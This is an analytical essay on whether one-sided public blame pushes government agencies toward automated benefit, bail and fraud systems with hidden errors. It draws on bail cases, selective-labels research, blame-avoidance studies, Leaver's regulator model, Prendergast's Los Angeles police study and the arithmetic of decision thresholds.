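# Does low public tolerance for visible failure push government agencies toward hidden AI harms?

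## The claim, and what counts as a visible or a hidden error

Government agencies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, whom to investigate for fraud and whom to hold in jail before trial. An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or prioritises official decisions about people, using either rules written by people or a model learned from past cases. All such systems make mistakes, as officials do, and the public hears about some of these mistakes far more often than others. Do agencies that suffer for their conspicuous mistakes end up with systems whose mistakes are scattered, uncounted or hard to attribute to anyone? Researchers in public administration, law and computer science have each studied parts of this question.

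Bail decisions show the difference between visible and hidden errors. On 22 August 2025 a man stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee, to death on a commuter train in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to WFDD's *Gov. Josh Stein signs criminal justice bill into law* (2025), a magistrate had in January released the man now accused of killing her, who then faced a misdemeanour charge, in return for a written promise to appear in court. Six weeks after the killing the governor signed a law that bars cashless bail for certain violent crimes and for many repeat offenders, narrows the discretion of magistrates and judges, and lets the state's chief justice suspend magistrates. A similar sequence began in Virginia a year later, when someone shot a 16-year-old dead in a crowded street. *Democrats erased no-bail starting points in 2021* (Kiser, 2026) reported that two of the three men charged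 had been free on other cases, and that two Republicans wanted to restore the presumptions against bail that the state had dropped.

Suppose that a magistrate jails a different man, one who would have gone home, hurt nobody and come back for his hearing. The jailed man may lose his job or his flat. No security video records the mistake, and no legislature meets about it. He can never prove that it was a mistake, because he had no chance to show that he would have behaved well if released.

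### Two kinds of error

In a benefit system, a wrongful payment occurs when the agency gives someone money or a benefit they are not entitled to, or more than they are entitled to. A wrongful refusal occurs when the agency denies, cuts off or underpays an entitled person, or charges someone with a debt or fraud that does not exist. Statisticians would call these errors false positives and false negatives, but which label fits which error depends on the software's purpose. An honest claimant loses money whether a fraud detector accuses them or an eligibility checker rejects them, yet the first error is a false positive and the second is a false negative.

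In bail decisions, releasing someone who then commits a crime corresponds to a wrongful payment, and holding someone who would have done no harm corresponds to a wrongful refusal. *Risky Business*, an article on clinical predictions of violence, notes that a mistaken finding of high risk can restrict a person's rights through commitment or a longer sentence, and that the label itself may add stigma.

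The analogy is imperfect in an important way, because entitlement is mostly a fact at the time of the decision, while dangerousness is a forecast. A reviewer with the payslips can check a year later whether a claimant earned less than the limit, but a sensible decision to release someone can still end badly. City Limits, a New York news outlet, cited a study of people whom the city's courts released before trial in 2001, which found that police arrested 17 per cent of them for new crimes and 3 per cent for violent ones. At that rate, a judge who releases a hundred such people should expect about three arrests for violence, each involving a victim and traceable to the judge's decision. Jailing all hundred would prevent those crimes but also lock up about 97 people whom the police would not have arrested for violence, and nobody, including the judge, could identify which 97 they were.

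### Four tests of visibility

A visible failure is a mistake that outsiders notice, count and can attribute to an agency or an official. A hidden error is one that falls on many people in small amounts, or that nobody counts, or that nobody can trace, so that it seldom brings blame. Four questions help to place a given mistake:

1. Does the harm fall in one event?
2. Can anyone observe what would have happened otherwise?
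3. Does an official statistic count it?
4. Can outsiders trace it to a decision-maker?

A killing on a train happens at one time and place. If the same amount of hardship is spread across many people, for example ten thousand households that each miss a week's money, a reporter has no single scene to describe and a legislator has no single victim to name a bill after.

A court can easily observe how a person behaves after release, but it cannot observe how a detained person would have behaved if released, so needless detentions stay hidden even when the court wants to find them. Refusals of benefits can be checked in part. An auditor can establish that a refused claimant was entitled to the money, though not how the household would have fared with it. Wrongful refusals therefore often stay hidden because nobody has checked, although the agency could.

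Official counting is the easiest of the four to change, since a government can start or stop it. Measurement is one-sided when a government counts and punishes one kind of error but leaves the opposite kind uncounted or unpunished. Von Hirsch (1972) made this complaint about prediction tables in *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons*. Drawing on the criminologist Leslie Wilkins, he argued that researchers judged a table by how many real reoffenders it caught, and rarely counted the harmless people it marked as dangerous. The few who did count them got discouraging results. In a sample of 2,132 men on parole in California, 26 per cent of the worst-scoring group did not violate their parole, and that group contained slightly under a tenth of all the violators. In another Californian study, more than half of the predicted violators were false alarms.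 Researchers could make these counts only because the state had released the men. Von Hirsch allowed that one-sided measurement is sometimes harmless. For example, an army with plenty of volunteers can ignore the suitable recruits it turns away, because rejection does them little damage.

A mistake is easy to trace to a person who signed an order. In 1996 Lorin Duckman, a judge in Brooklyn, lowered bail to $2,000 for a man who had beaten his girlfriend and had by then spent 40 days in custody without trial on a misdemeanour. Three weeks after his release, the man killed her and himself. The mayor and the governor called for Duckman's removal, and in 1997 a state commission removed him for more than a dozen instances of misconduct. City Limits reported that those charges emerged only after the bail decision had made him a target. A refused benefit is seldom so easy to trace to one person,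 because the refusal may result from a statute, a contractor's code, a clerk's keystroke or a form that the claimant never received.

### Hard cases

The tests can give different results for the same error. A needless detention fails two of them, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had been released, and no statistic counts needless detentions. Anyone can read the judge's name on the order, but knowing who is responsible does not help when nobody can establish that the detention was an error.

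Severity can also get an official into trouble. New York removed Henry Bauer, a judge in Troy, in 2004 for setting bail at $25,000 for a defendant accused of stealing cigarettes. A reader could see the mistake by comparing the sum with the offence, without knowing how the man would have behaved if released. Strictness does not always protect an official from blame. City Limits describes the anger over a man implicated in three murders in Newark while out on $150,000 bail in another case. Critics judged the bail decision by its outcome, and part of their anger was that he was out at all.

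Wrongful payments are not inherently visible either. A claimant can conceal wages for ten years and receive wrongful payments that nobody notices. Small overpayments spread across a million households get no press coverage until auditors sample the files and publish an error rate. If "visible failure" meant "wrongful payment", it would be true by definition that agencies under pressure over visible failures worry about wrongful payments. Because the two differ, anyone who makes this claim about a programme has to show that its wrongful payments were the visible errors.

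The hardest harms to classify are those that start out hidden and become scandals once someone adds up the individual cases. This happened with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their income. Each demand looked like a private dispute about one person's earnings, but together they amounted to a national failure. Since visibility changes over time, officials' incentives depend on how visible they expected the harm to be when they chose the design. Officials who expect to have moved on before anyone adds up the cases have little to fear from a later scandal.

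Automation can hide errors, but it can also help expose them. If software applies one faulty rule to a thousand claimants, they all have the same grievance, and a claimant who defeats the rule in court may defeat it for everyone. Different mistakes by a thousand caseworkers would instead produce a thousand separate grievances. This is a reason to doubt that software hides errors well in the long run.

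### Selective labels

The missing record of how the detained man would have behaved is an example of what computer scientists call the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a machine learning model learns to predict. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, deals with data in which earlier human choices determine which outcomes are recorded. For example, a court learns whether a defendant skips a hearing only if a judge has released that defendant. The records of people in custody can also be misleading. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that a detained defendant appears in court because of the detention, so the appearance is no evidence that the person would have come if released.

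Released people are an unreliable guide to how jailed people would have behaved, even when they match on age, charge and record. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judging, explains that judges also act on things no database holds, perhaps a defendant's manner or a lawyer's remark. If they jail people partly on those grounds, the jailed and the released are not random samples of one population, even if their files look alike. The New York figure of 3 per cent has a similar limitation, because it describes only people whom judges had chosen to release.

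*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes clear that a model trained on such records doesn't estimate what its developers want to know. They want to know whether a given person is likely to stay out of trouble, but the model estimates whether the person would do so given that a judge already expected it. Some methods fill in the missing outcomes by assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that records a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject the same sort of case. This recovers lost information if the decision-makers were right. But if they shared a prejudice, for instance against claimants with irregular wages, the assumption builds that prejudice into the data, and anyone who later checks the model against those data will find it accurate.

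*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a method called contraction that gets around part of this difficulty. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70, and the court assigns cases at random so that both see the same mix of people. The algorithm picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for jail, and the recorded crimes of the remaining 70 are compared with those of the 70 the strict judge released. This avoids guessing how a jailed defendant would have behaved. But the comparison leaves out the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, and its result would be the same if all ten were harmless. The method can therefore rank algorithms against judges, but it doesn't identify needless detentions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, still treated selective labels as the core obstacle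 to testing such systems, but welcomed newer statistical methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues had tried in a real criminal justice setting.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) observes that the problem extends to any decision that screens people in or out. Benefit agencies mostly make decisions of this kind. An agency that reviews the cases it pays will find its wrongful payments, but unless it also reviews the cases it turned away, it will have no record of wrongful refusals, however many there are. Fraud detection has a similar problem, because an agency learns who cheated only among the people it investigated. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, describes the resulting loop in policing, in which a system sends officers to a district, the officers make arrests there, and the arrests become new data that seem to confirm the original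 prediction.

Automation can widen this gap in the records. Contraction works only when some decision-makers are more lenient than others. If an agency replaces its caseworkers with one rule that refuses every claimant of a certain type, its records will have no paid claimants of that type to compare with. To find out which refusals were wrong, the agency would have to pay some of these claimants deliberately or check a sample of its refusals.

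### Three meanings of "opaque"

Critics of automated decisions often call them opaque, which can mean three things. An error is unobserved if nobody has recorded it. It is unattributable if people know it happened but cannot connect it to anyone who made a decision. A system is technically inscrutable if even experts cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. Busuioc, who builds on the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three phases, in which an overseer obtains information, demands an explanation and may then impose consequences. Each kind of opacity obstructs roughly one phase. The overseer has no information about an unrecorded error, cannot get a proper explanation of an inscrutable system, and cannot impose consequences if nobody can be identified as responsible. Deliberate secrecy can produce any of these effects, which is why Cofone and Strandburg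 (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, separate deliberate opacity from technical opacity.

Only inscrutability requires complicated technology. A rule that stops a benefit when a form is ten days late is simple, but its errors are unobserved if nobody counts the entitled people it cuts off. Its errors are also almost impossible to attribute if a legislature set the deadline, a ministry chose the penalty, a contractor wrote the code and the post office lost the form.

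In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) provide some technical basis for this distinction by sorting government systems into five classes. The most important difference here is between hand-coded systems, whose rules a person wrote, and systems that learn their rules from data. The benefit platforms of Florida, Texas and California were hand-coded, and they typically failed because someone had translated policy into code incorrectly. A written rule can also cause harm that isn't apparent from its wording. For example, a rule that declines benefits after six months of continuous unemployment may discriminate against women on maternity leave, even though every official can read it. A system may also contain thousands of intersecting rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

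Some learned models can be readily inspected. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using a logistic regression, a simple statistical model whose weights an auditor can read one by one. An auditor may well find that easier than untangling a large hand-coded benefit system. Evidence about one class of system therefore does not necessarily apply to another. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 influential papers and found that 41 per cent drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support.

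### The claim as four premises

The claim is that strict accountability for visible failures pushes agencies towards automated systems with hidden errors. It rests on four premises:

1. Overseers and the public punish visible failures more heavily than hidden errors that do comparable harm.
2. Agencies respond to this by blame avoidance, that is, by choosing actions, rules or organisational forms because they reduce the blame the agency may receive.
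3. The design of a decision system lets an agency trade one kind of error for the other.
4. Automation makes the resulting errors harder to attribute than the same errors would be if officials had made them.

If the last one alone were false, a weaker claim would still hold, that agencies move their errors out of sight but software plays no special role in this.

Unequal punishment is hard to establish because the claim concerns errors of "comparable harm". North Carolina changed its law after a killing, which most people think is far worse than a needless month in jail, so the heavier punishment may be ordinary justice. Better evidence would hold the harm fixed and vary its visibility, either in an experiment with invented cases or in records of what happened to officials after wrongful payments and wrongful refusals of similar size. If officials lost their posts about as often for one as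 for the other, the claim's starting premise would be wrong. Judge Bauer is only one such case.

Testimony from insiders is weak evidence that agencies respond to this pressure. A public defender told City Limits that judges set bail out of fear of front-page coverage, while the court system's spokesman said that judges overwhelmingly follow the law. Both had a side to defend. Stronger evidence would be a rise in wrongful refusals after overseers raise the penalty for wrongful payments. But scrutiny could plausibly make an agency more careful, so that both kinds of error fall. That result would count heavily against the claim, and only an agency that measures both errors could detect it.

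The premise that a design lets an agency trade one kind of error for the other is technical, and it is the easiest of the four to test. Most scoring systems have a threshold, an estimated probability of ineligibility or risk above which the system flags, stops or refuses a case. An evaluator can move the threshold and count the errors of each kind. The Californian parole scores give a small example. Widening the high-risk group from the worst score band to the worst-scoring third raised the share of all violators inside it from just under 10 per cent to 46 per cent, but it also raised the share of people in the group who kept to their parole from 26 to 33 per cent. The premise would be in doubt only if no such adjustment existed. It would matter less where better data could reduce both errors at once, because an agency that traded one for the other would be passing up an improvement.

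The evidence on attribution could easily go against the claim. Software logs can show which rule the system applied on which day, a record few caseworkers could reconstruct from memory. Rystrøm and colleagues credit hand-coded systems with better traceability but warn that such systems diffuse accountability. Both can be true, because an investigator may find the faulty line of code quickly and still not find anyone who answers for it. Experiments can test how much blame people assign when an official and an algorithm make the same mistake, and court files can show whether claimants managed to identify someone responsible.

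A case study alone cannot settle the causal question. As with selective labels, researchers have good records only on cases that came to light, such as Robodebt or MiDAS, Michigan's system for finding unemployment fraud. An agency that hid its errors successfully leaves no commission of inquiry or court file to study. A system could also produce many wrongful refusals without anyone fearing blame, because a government wanted to save money, an official believed that cheating was everywhere or a contractor misread a statute. Case studies can still help, since internal documents sometimes reveal what officials feared and knew. A single case can also weaken the claim, for instance if an agency under no pressure about overpayments built the same kind of system. To show cause, researchers need to compare agencies with similar budgets but different scrutiny, or one agency before and after its scrutiny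 changes. It would be especially informative if overseers began to punish wrongful refusals and wrongful payments then rose, because the wish to save money could not explain that rise.

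## How officials behave when some mistakes are punished more than others

Political scientists and economists studied how officials avoid blame long before agencies used machine learning. Their work bears on the first two premises, that overseers and the public punish visible failures more heavily than hidden ones and that agencies adapt to this. Most of the evidence comes from elections, electricity regulation and policing, where people rather than AI systems made the decisions.

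### Avoiding blame before and after the event

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones. Weaver traced this to a negativity bias among voters, who react more strongly to losses, real or threatened, than to gains. In response, politicians keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to someone else, or switch to the popular side once they can see which it is. They also give up discretion, even when using it would win them credit. For example, a law that raises pensions automatically with inflation spares legislators a difficult vote every year, but they no longer get credit for the increase.

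The political scientist Christopher Hood later sorted ways of avoiding blame into three types. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) collects examples of them. Presentational strategies change what people think of an event, as when a criticised minister justifies a decision or reframes the debate about it. Agency strategies change who is responsible, as when officials who grant early parole to potentially dangerous prisoners rely on a commission of experts to support the decision, which they often do. Policy strategies change rules or routines, such as by introducing automatic indexing. An automated decision system could serve as a policy strategy, because a fixed rule removes discretion, or as an agency strategy, because it places a contractor or a model between the official and the decision.

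Hinterleitner and Sager add a distinction between anticipatory and reactive blame avoidance. An official who anticipates trouble tries to keep it from reaching the public, and arranges for others to share the responsibility in case it does. Once the trouble is public, the official has to rely mostly on presentation, because a hurried reorganisation is hard to carry out and looks insincere. The claim about automated systems is almost entirely about anticipation, since an agency chooses a design years before anyone complains about the results.

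Anticipation is hard to study because when it works, nothing happens. Hinterleitner and Sager warn against inferring motives from structures. A programme split among three departments and a contractor may deflect blame very well even if nobody split it for that purpose. They suggest comparing policy areas that carry different risks of blame, or tracing an arrangement back to the people who created it. They expect to find more anticipation in areas prone to crisis, because an official who has hidden or delegated a decision can't claim credit if it turns out well. In one of their examples, officials with discretion over a controversial policy can lower their risk of blame by applying it more strictly, in a way that pleases their constituents.

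### Good and bad scores

*Politicians happy to blame public servants* (Donaldson, 2018) describes experiments in which Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen tested whether Danish elected politicians use performance data to reward good management as well as punish bad management. Politicians who received the data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible for results, but only when the data showed poor performance. Left-wing politicians were less likely to hold education officials responsible for poor results if they had heard that the teachers' unions distrusted the data, while the unions' view did not sway conservatives. Moynihan and Nielsen concluded that officials who understand this have an incentive "not to foster high performance, but to avoid negative low performance scores". That inference is reasonable, but the experiments observed only politicians, not officials.

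The public shows a similar asymmetry. In *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025) told 2,277 people in Germany that satisfaction with street cleaning in a town had risen or fallen. Respondents were more willing to punish the mayor and the municipal cleaning unit for a decline than to reward them for an improvement. They held the unit highly responsible in both cases. They held the mayor less responsible, though somewhat more so for an improvement than for a decline. So unelected officials can't expect the public to overlook them, even though the public can't directly discipline a street-cleaning unit.

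The Danish experiments come closer to testing visibility, since politicians who saw poor figures held bureaucrats more responsible than politicians who saw no figures. But neither study compared two similarly harmful errors, only one of which was counted. Negativity bias alone does not favour one kind of error over the other, because a wrongful refusal is also a loss, and a much larger one for the claimant than a wrongful payment is for any one taxpayer. The bias works against claimants only if wrongful payments produce a bad score and wrongful refusals produce none. The first premise therefore rests partly on experiments showing that people punish failure more than they reward success. It also rests partly on the near-truism that nobody gets angry about a failure they have never heard of, but how officials respond to this uneven blame is less obvious.

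### A regulator who wants to be right

Fear of criticism can distort officials' decisions even when they aren't selfish. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modeled a regulator who wants to decide correctly but also wants others to think she is competent. The phrase "minimal squawk" comes from the economist George Hilton, who used it in 1972 for regulators who pacified companies in the hope of a job.

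The regulator in the model oversees an electricity company whose costs are either low or high, with equal probability. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only an imperfect signal of them. She must choose between being tough (cutting the company's permitted revenue), which is correct if costs are low, and being generous (leaving it unchanged), which is correct if costs are high. Some regulators get more accurate signals than others. Each regulator knows how accurate hers are, but the company and the professional peers and future employers whose opinion she cares about do not.

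The company prefers generosity whatever its costs, so it announces that it will complain in public if the official is tough when its costs are high, and will keep quiet if she is generous. Her peers can then tell whether a tough decision was right, because the company complains only if it was wrong, but they never find out whether a generous decision was right.

The regulator gains satisfaction W from a correct decision and δμ from her reputation, where μ is the probability her peers assign to her being able and δ is the weight she puts on their opinion. Suppose that able regulators read costs correctly 90 per cent of the time and weaker ones 60 per cent, that the two types are equally common, and that all of them act on their readings. Her peers learn nothing about her ability from a generous decision, so μ stays at 0.5. A tough decision raises μ to 0.6 if it proves right and lowers it to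 0.2 if it proves wrong.

When a regulator receives a signal that costs are low, her best choice depends on her ability. If she is able, being tough leaves her reputation at 0.56 on average (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2), so she is tough. If she is weaker, being tough leaves it at only 0.44 on average, less than the 0.5 she is sure of if she is generous. Toughness still has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, against 40 per cent for generosity. But she is tempted to be generous once the reputational loss, 0.06δ, exceeds the satisfaction she gives up, 0.2W, which happens when δ is more than about 3.3 times W.

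In equilibrium, weaker regulators can't always be generous. If they were, their peers would treat any tough decision as proof of ability, and a weaker regulator would gain by being tough. So she sometimes follows her signal and sometimes ignores it to be generous. The more she cares about her reputation, the more often she ignores it.

If a critic exposes only wrongly generous decisions, weaker regulators become too tough instead. In Leaver's model, scrutiny distorts decisions only when it is one-sided. If the critic exposes every mistake, a weak regulator has no safe choice, and if the critic exposes none, her choice does not affect her reputation. An agency under heavy scrutiny for both kinds of error should therefore behave better than one under moderate scrutiny for a single kind.

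### The test on electricity prices

Leaver tested the model on the commissions that regulate electricity companies in American states. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and one with a long term can enjoy the satisfaction of a good decision for years before looking for another job, so reputation should matter less to her. Longer terms should therefore lead to more official price reviews when a company's costs are falling, which is when a review threatens the company. The rival theory, regulatory capture, is that companies buy regulators' favour. It predicts fewer reviews under longer terms, because a corrupt relationship takes time to build.

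Leaver followed 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. With a term of six years rather than five, a company's chance of facing a review in a given year was 6.3 percentage points higher on average. The difference was 12.4 points for companies whose costs had fallen the most, and there was none for those whose costs had risen the most. Each extra year of term also went with household prices 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver put this at about $20 a year for an average household, which looks too high because the calculation assumes that a household used 105 million BTU of electricity, or nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours. American homes in those years used roughly 9,000, which would make the saving about $6.

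A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion, but with less certainty. In the five states that changed their commissioners' terms, mostly by shortening them, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per cent in 1990. In the 24 states that kept long terms throughout, it fell from 57 per cent to about 25 per cent. The difference between the two declines was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

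One worry about these results is that companies can request reviews when they want higher prices, and the records do not consistently show who asked. But if longer terms had mainly produced more company requests, prices should have been higher under them, and they were lower. Another worry is that commissioners with longer terms may know their job better. However, reviews dropped soon after states cut terms, when the sitting commissioners had lost none of their experience. Leaver accepted that following individual commissioners over time would be the cleanest test. The results are strong evidence against capture and suggestive evidence that fear of criticism explains the pattern.

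### Clients who complain and clients who keep quiet

A benefit claimant usually knows better than anyone whether a decision was right, but also wants the money. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast 2003) models this situation. An official decides, on imperfect evidence, whether to give a client something. The client knows the right decision, but the official's superior can discover it only through a costly investigation, and so investigates mainly when somebody complains. Clients who are wrongly refused will complain, while those who are wrongly favoured will keep quiet.

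Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence favours refusing a claim and is right 80 per cent of the time. An official who refuses has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. A wrongly refused client will complain, and if superiors investigate every complaint, the official runs a 20 per cent risk of punishment. An official who pays has an 80 per cent chance of being wrong, but nobody complains. If superiors check one payment in ten, the risk of punishment is only 8 per cent, so paying is safer for the official even though the client is probably not entitled to the money.

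An agency that wants its officials to refuse when they should can check more than a quarter of payments or investigate fewer than 40 per cent of valid complaints. Prendergast showed that its best policy is to do some of both, so it will ignore some credible complaints and inspect some cases in which nothing seems wrong. It may also delay decisions until its officials are surer of them. Under some conditions, the agency ends up investigating more often and correcting fewer mistakes. In *Bureaucratic Responses*, Prendergast (2016) went further and argued that bureaucracies ignore their clients' most credible complaints.

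This makes blame avoidance harder to identify. Managers may brush off refused claimants to stop staff from giving in to everyone who might complain, rather than to protect the agency. Hiring can also make an agency harsh even if it doesn't fear blame. Prendergast (2001), in *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, argued that agencies tend to recruit people who are biased against clients, because such people have more reason to make an effort in a job that is hard to monitor.

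### The Los Angeles police

Prendergast's best evidence comes from a police force that changed its treatment of complaints twice in five years. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) begins with the scandal over an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area of Los Angeles, where one officer had robbed a bank and another had stolen cocaine from the evidence room. In 1998 the department began to investigate every public complaint against an officer. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department dismissed 60 officers in 1998, after removing an average of 13 a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997. Many cases took more than a year, and the department would not promote or transfer an officer while a case was open.

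By late 2002 the backlog was so large that the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. It did not publicise the change. The number of complaints it upheld fell from 3,256 in the first half of 2002 to 916 in the first half of 2006.

The police made far fewer arrests between the two reforms. The number of arrests per recorded crime fell by 40 per cent from 1998 to 2002 and was back at its old level by 2006. For the more serious crimes alone, it fell by 29 per cent and then regained about half the loss. People in the department called the new style of patrol "drive and wave", because officers drove past trouble without getting out of the car. In a 2003 survey, more than 90 per cent of officers agreed that the threat of complaints kept the police from being proactive.

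To check whether a change in crime across the region explained the swing, Prendergast looked at other forces. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department polices nearby towns and did not change its complaints system. Its arrest rate varied by no more than 4 per cent after 1998. The rate was also fairly steady at the nine sheriff's stations surrounded by areas that the city police patrol. Arrests inside the city by the FBI, the California Highway Patrol and other agencies did not follow the pattern either.

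The officers had replaced an error that people would report with one that hardly anyone could detect. A suspect who is treated roughly knows what happened and which officer did it, but a burglary victim can't tell whether the police failed to find the burglar or never looked, because even in ordinary times only about a fifth of serious crimes lead to an arrest. In the first quarter of 2005 the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, and only nine concerned a failure to investigate properly. Most of the others were about procedure, such as not fastening a prisoner's seat belt.

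The size of the effect is less certain than the headline figure suggests. When Prendergast compared the city's stations with the sheriff's, the average fall in the arrest rate for serious crimes between 1999 and 2002 was 26 per cent, but only 12 per cent when busier stations and more common crimes counted for more. The timing also leaves some doubt, because the large fall began in 2000, two years after the reform. Prendergast attributes the delay to the slow complaints process. The arrest data start in 1997, so they can't show whether the rate was already falling before then. The scandal may also have reduced arrests by making the public less willing to help the police. The rebound is more convincing evidence than the fall because an administrative backlog caused the second reform, and most residents never heard of it.

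The fall in arrests may also have been partly a good thing. Prendergast declined to call the reform inefficient, since people disagree about how much aggressive policing is worth, and some of the lost arrests may have been possible only with excessive force. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, an early account of the research, reports that shootings involving officers fell by 45 per cent in 1998. But homicides in the city rose by 49 per cent between 1998 and 2002, while homicides in the sheriff's areas did not change. That comparison is weakened by the fact that the city's homicides had previously been falling faster.

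The second reform also had drawbacks. Use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third after 2002, and police stops of drivers and pedestrians rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to 869,000 in 2004. Between 2007 and 2009, the department received 800 complaints of racial profiling and upheld none of them. Relaxing the pressure brought arrests back up, but it also left people with real grievances little hope of redress.

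### Who is watching

The Los Angeles case is good evidence for the second premise, that officials respond when overseers punish one kind of mistake more than another. But the police there became more lenient, while the worry about benefit systems is that officials and their software become too strict. The direction depends on who can detect a mistake and report it. Complaints from clients push officials towards leniency, because the people who complain are those treated harshly. Auditors who examine only payments push officials towards refusing claims, because these auditors can find wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals.

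To see this, suppose that in the example of the benefit official the evidence now favours the claimant, and is again right 80 per cent of the time. Auditors check half of all payments, so paying carries a 10 per cent risk of punishment (half of the 20 per cent of payments that are mistaken). Many refused claimants don't know that they were entitled, or can't face an appeal, so only one wrongful refusal in ten leads to an investigation. Refusing therefore carries an 8 per cent risk (a tenth of the 80 per cent of refusals that are mistaken). An official who wants to avoid punishment will refuse a claimant who is probably entitled.

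Here auditors look at more payments and fewer refused claimants get a hearing, but the official is no harsher or more dishonest than before. The drop in hearings departs from Prendergast's model, in which complaining takes almost no effort and every wrongly refused client does it. These claimants are much more like crime victims in Los Angeles, who could not tell whether the police had let them down.

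Routine procedures can expose some mistakes more than others, even if no critic planned it. In the utility commissions Leaver studied, starting a review revealed the company's costs in a formal hearing, while doing nothing left no such record. A benefit programme that audits its payments but not its refusals has the opposite gap, since its audits can catch wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals. American food assistance comes close to this, because its payment error rate leaves out households that the states wrongly turned away.

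Pressure over visible failures therefore does not push every agency in the same direction. In a programme whose refused claimants have lawyers, quick appeals and sympathetic legislators, the hidden errors may well be wrongful payments. Accountability can be blamed for a wave of wrongful refusals only if overseers were counting payments and refused people had no effective way to complain. Evidence that officials knew this when they chose the system would strengthen the case. The police officers and utility commissioners in these studies were adjusting their own decisions, often case by case. Neither Leaver nor Prendergast studied the choice of software that will make a million decisions, which is a different act and usually falls to different people.

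### Leaders who accept blame

Blame avoidance may also be a poor strategy. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) ran survey experiments in the United States in which people read about a real or invented crisis. Participants were randomly told that the elected executive in charge had accepted the blame, shifted it to others, or done neither. Executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who shifted it, and shifting it either made no difference to support or reduced it. The result held for more and less severe crises and after allowing for partisanship. Accepting blame seems to have helped because it made people think better of the executive as a leader. If officials understood this, they might have less reason to hide their mistakes.

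But this finding is about how to respond once a crisis is public, while the claim about automated systems is about what officials do beforehand. Miller and Reeves note that executives are better off avoiding crises altogether, and a system whose errors nobody counts makes a scandal less likely. The perceived risk of blame also matters more here than the actual risk. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that people avoid blame when they feel threatened by it, whether or not the threat is real.

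The result probably does not carry over to career officials. Voters judge a governor on many things at once, and they can take an admission of fault as a sign of character. A benefit manager or a police officer answers to superiors, auditors and disciplinary boards, whose job is to establish whether a particular mistake occurred. An officer in Los Angeles who admitted to a complaint would have given investigators the evidence they needed. The Danish experiments suggest that politicians, too, hold bureaucrats responsible when the figures are bad. A minister who publicly takes responsibility might still help the staff below by taking some of the blame they would otherwise receive. Researchers could usefully test whether the result holds when career officials admit the mistake and their superiors, rather than voters, judge them.

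## How the design of a system decides which errors it makes

When an agency sets up an automated system, it makes one choice that applies to everybody. The third premise is that this choice lets the agency trade one kind of error for the other. Simple arithmetic shows how the trade works in a system that scores cases, and how fear of blame can shift it.

### A threshold that follows blame

Suppose a system estimates the probability r that a claimant is ineligible. Let c_s be the cost of a wrongful refusal (s for stopping the payment) and c_p the cost of a wrongful payment. If the agency stops the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − r, so it should expect a cost of (1 − r) × c_s. If it pays, it should expect a cost of r × c_p. Stopping is the cheaper choice when r × c_p is larger than (1 − r) × c_s, which rearranges to:

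r > c_s / (c_s + c_p)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If both errors do equal harm, it is 0.5, and the agency should refuse only claimants who are more likely than not to be ineligible. If a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the threshold rises to 0.8.

If the managers who set the threshold care only about blame, they weight the cost of each error by the chance that it brings blame, which is q_s for a wrongful refusal and q_p for a wrongful payment. The threshold becomes q_s c_s / (q_s c_s + q_p c_p). When c_s = c_p, q_s = 0.1 and q_p = 0.9, it falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

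If 1,000 claimants each have a 20 per cent chance of being ineligible, an agency that stops payment only when that chance exceeds a threshold of 0.5 will pay all of them, and about 200 of the payments will be wrong. With a threshold of 0.1, it will refuse all of them, and about 800 of the refusals will be wrong. If the agency is blamed for 90 per cent of wrongful payments but only 10 per cent of wrongful refusals, lowering the threshold quadruples its errors but reduces the number it can expect to be blamed for from 180 to 80.

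The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two chances, q_s and q_p. If overseers halve both, to 0.05 and 0.45, the threshold stays at 0.1. If they instead raise q_s to 0.9 or cut q_p to 0.1, it returns to 0.5. This fits Leaver's finding that scrutiny distorts decisions when it is one-sided.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that managers don't care about the harm they do. If they cared equally about harm and blame, the threshold would be about 0.37 and the agency would pay all 1,000 claimants. The agency would stop all 1,000 payments only if managers gave blame more than six times as much weight as harm. The formula therefore shows which way one-sided blame pushes decisions, but it can't show that the push is strong enough to change many of them.

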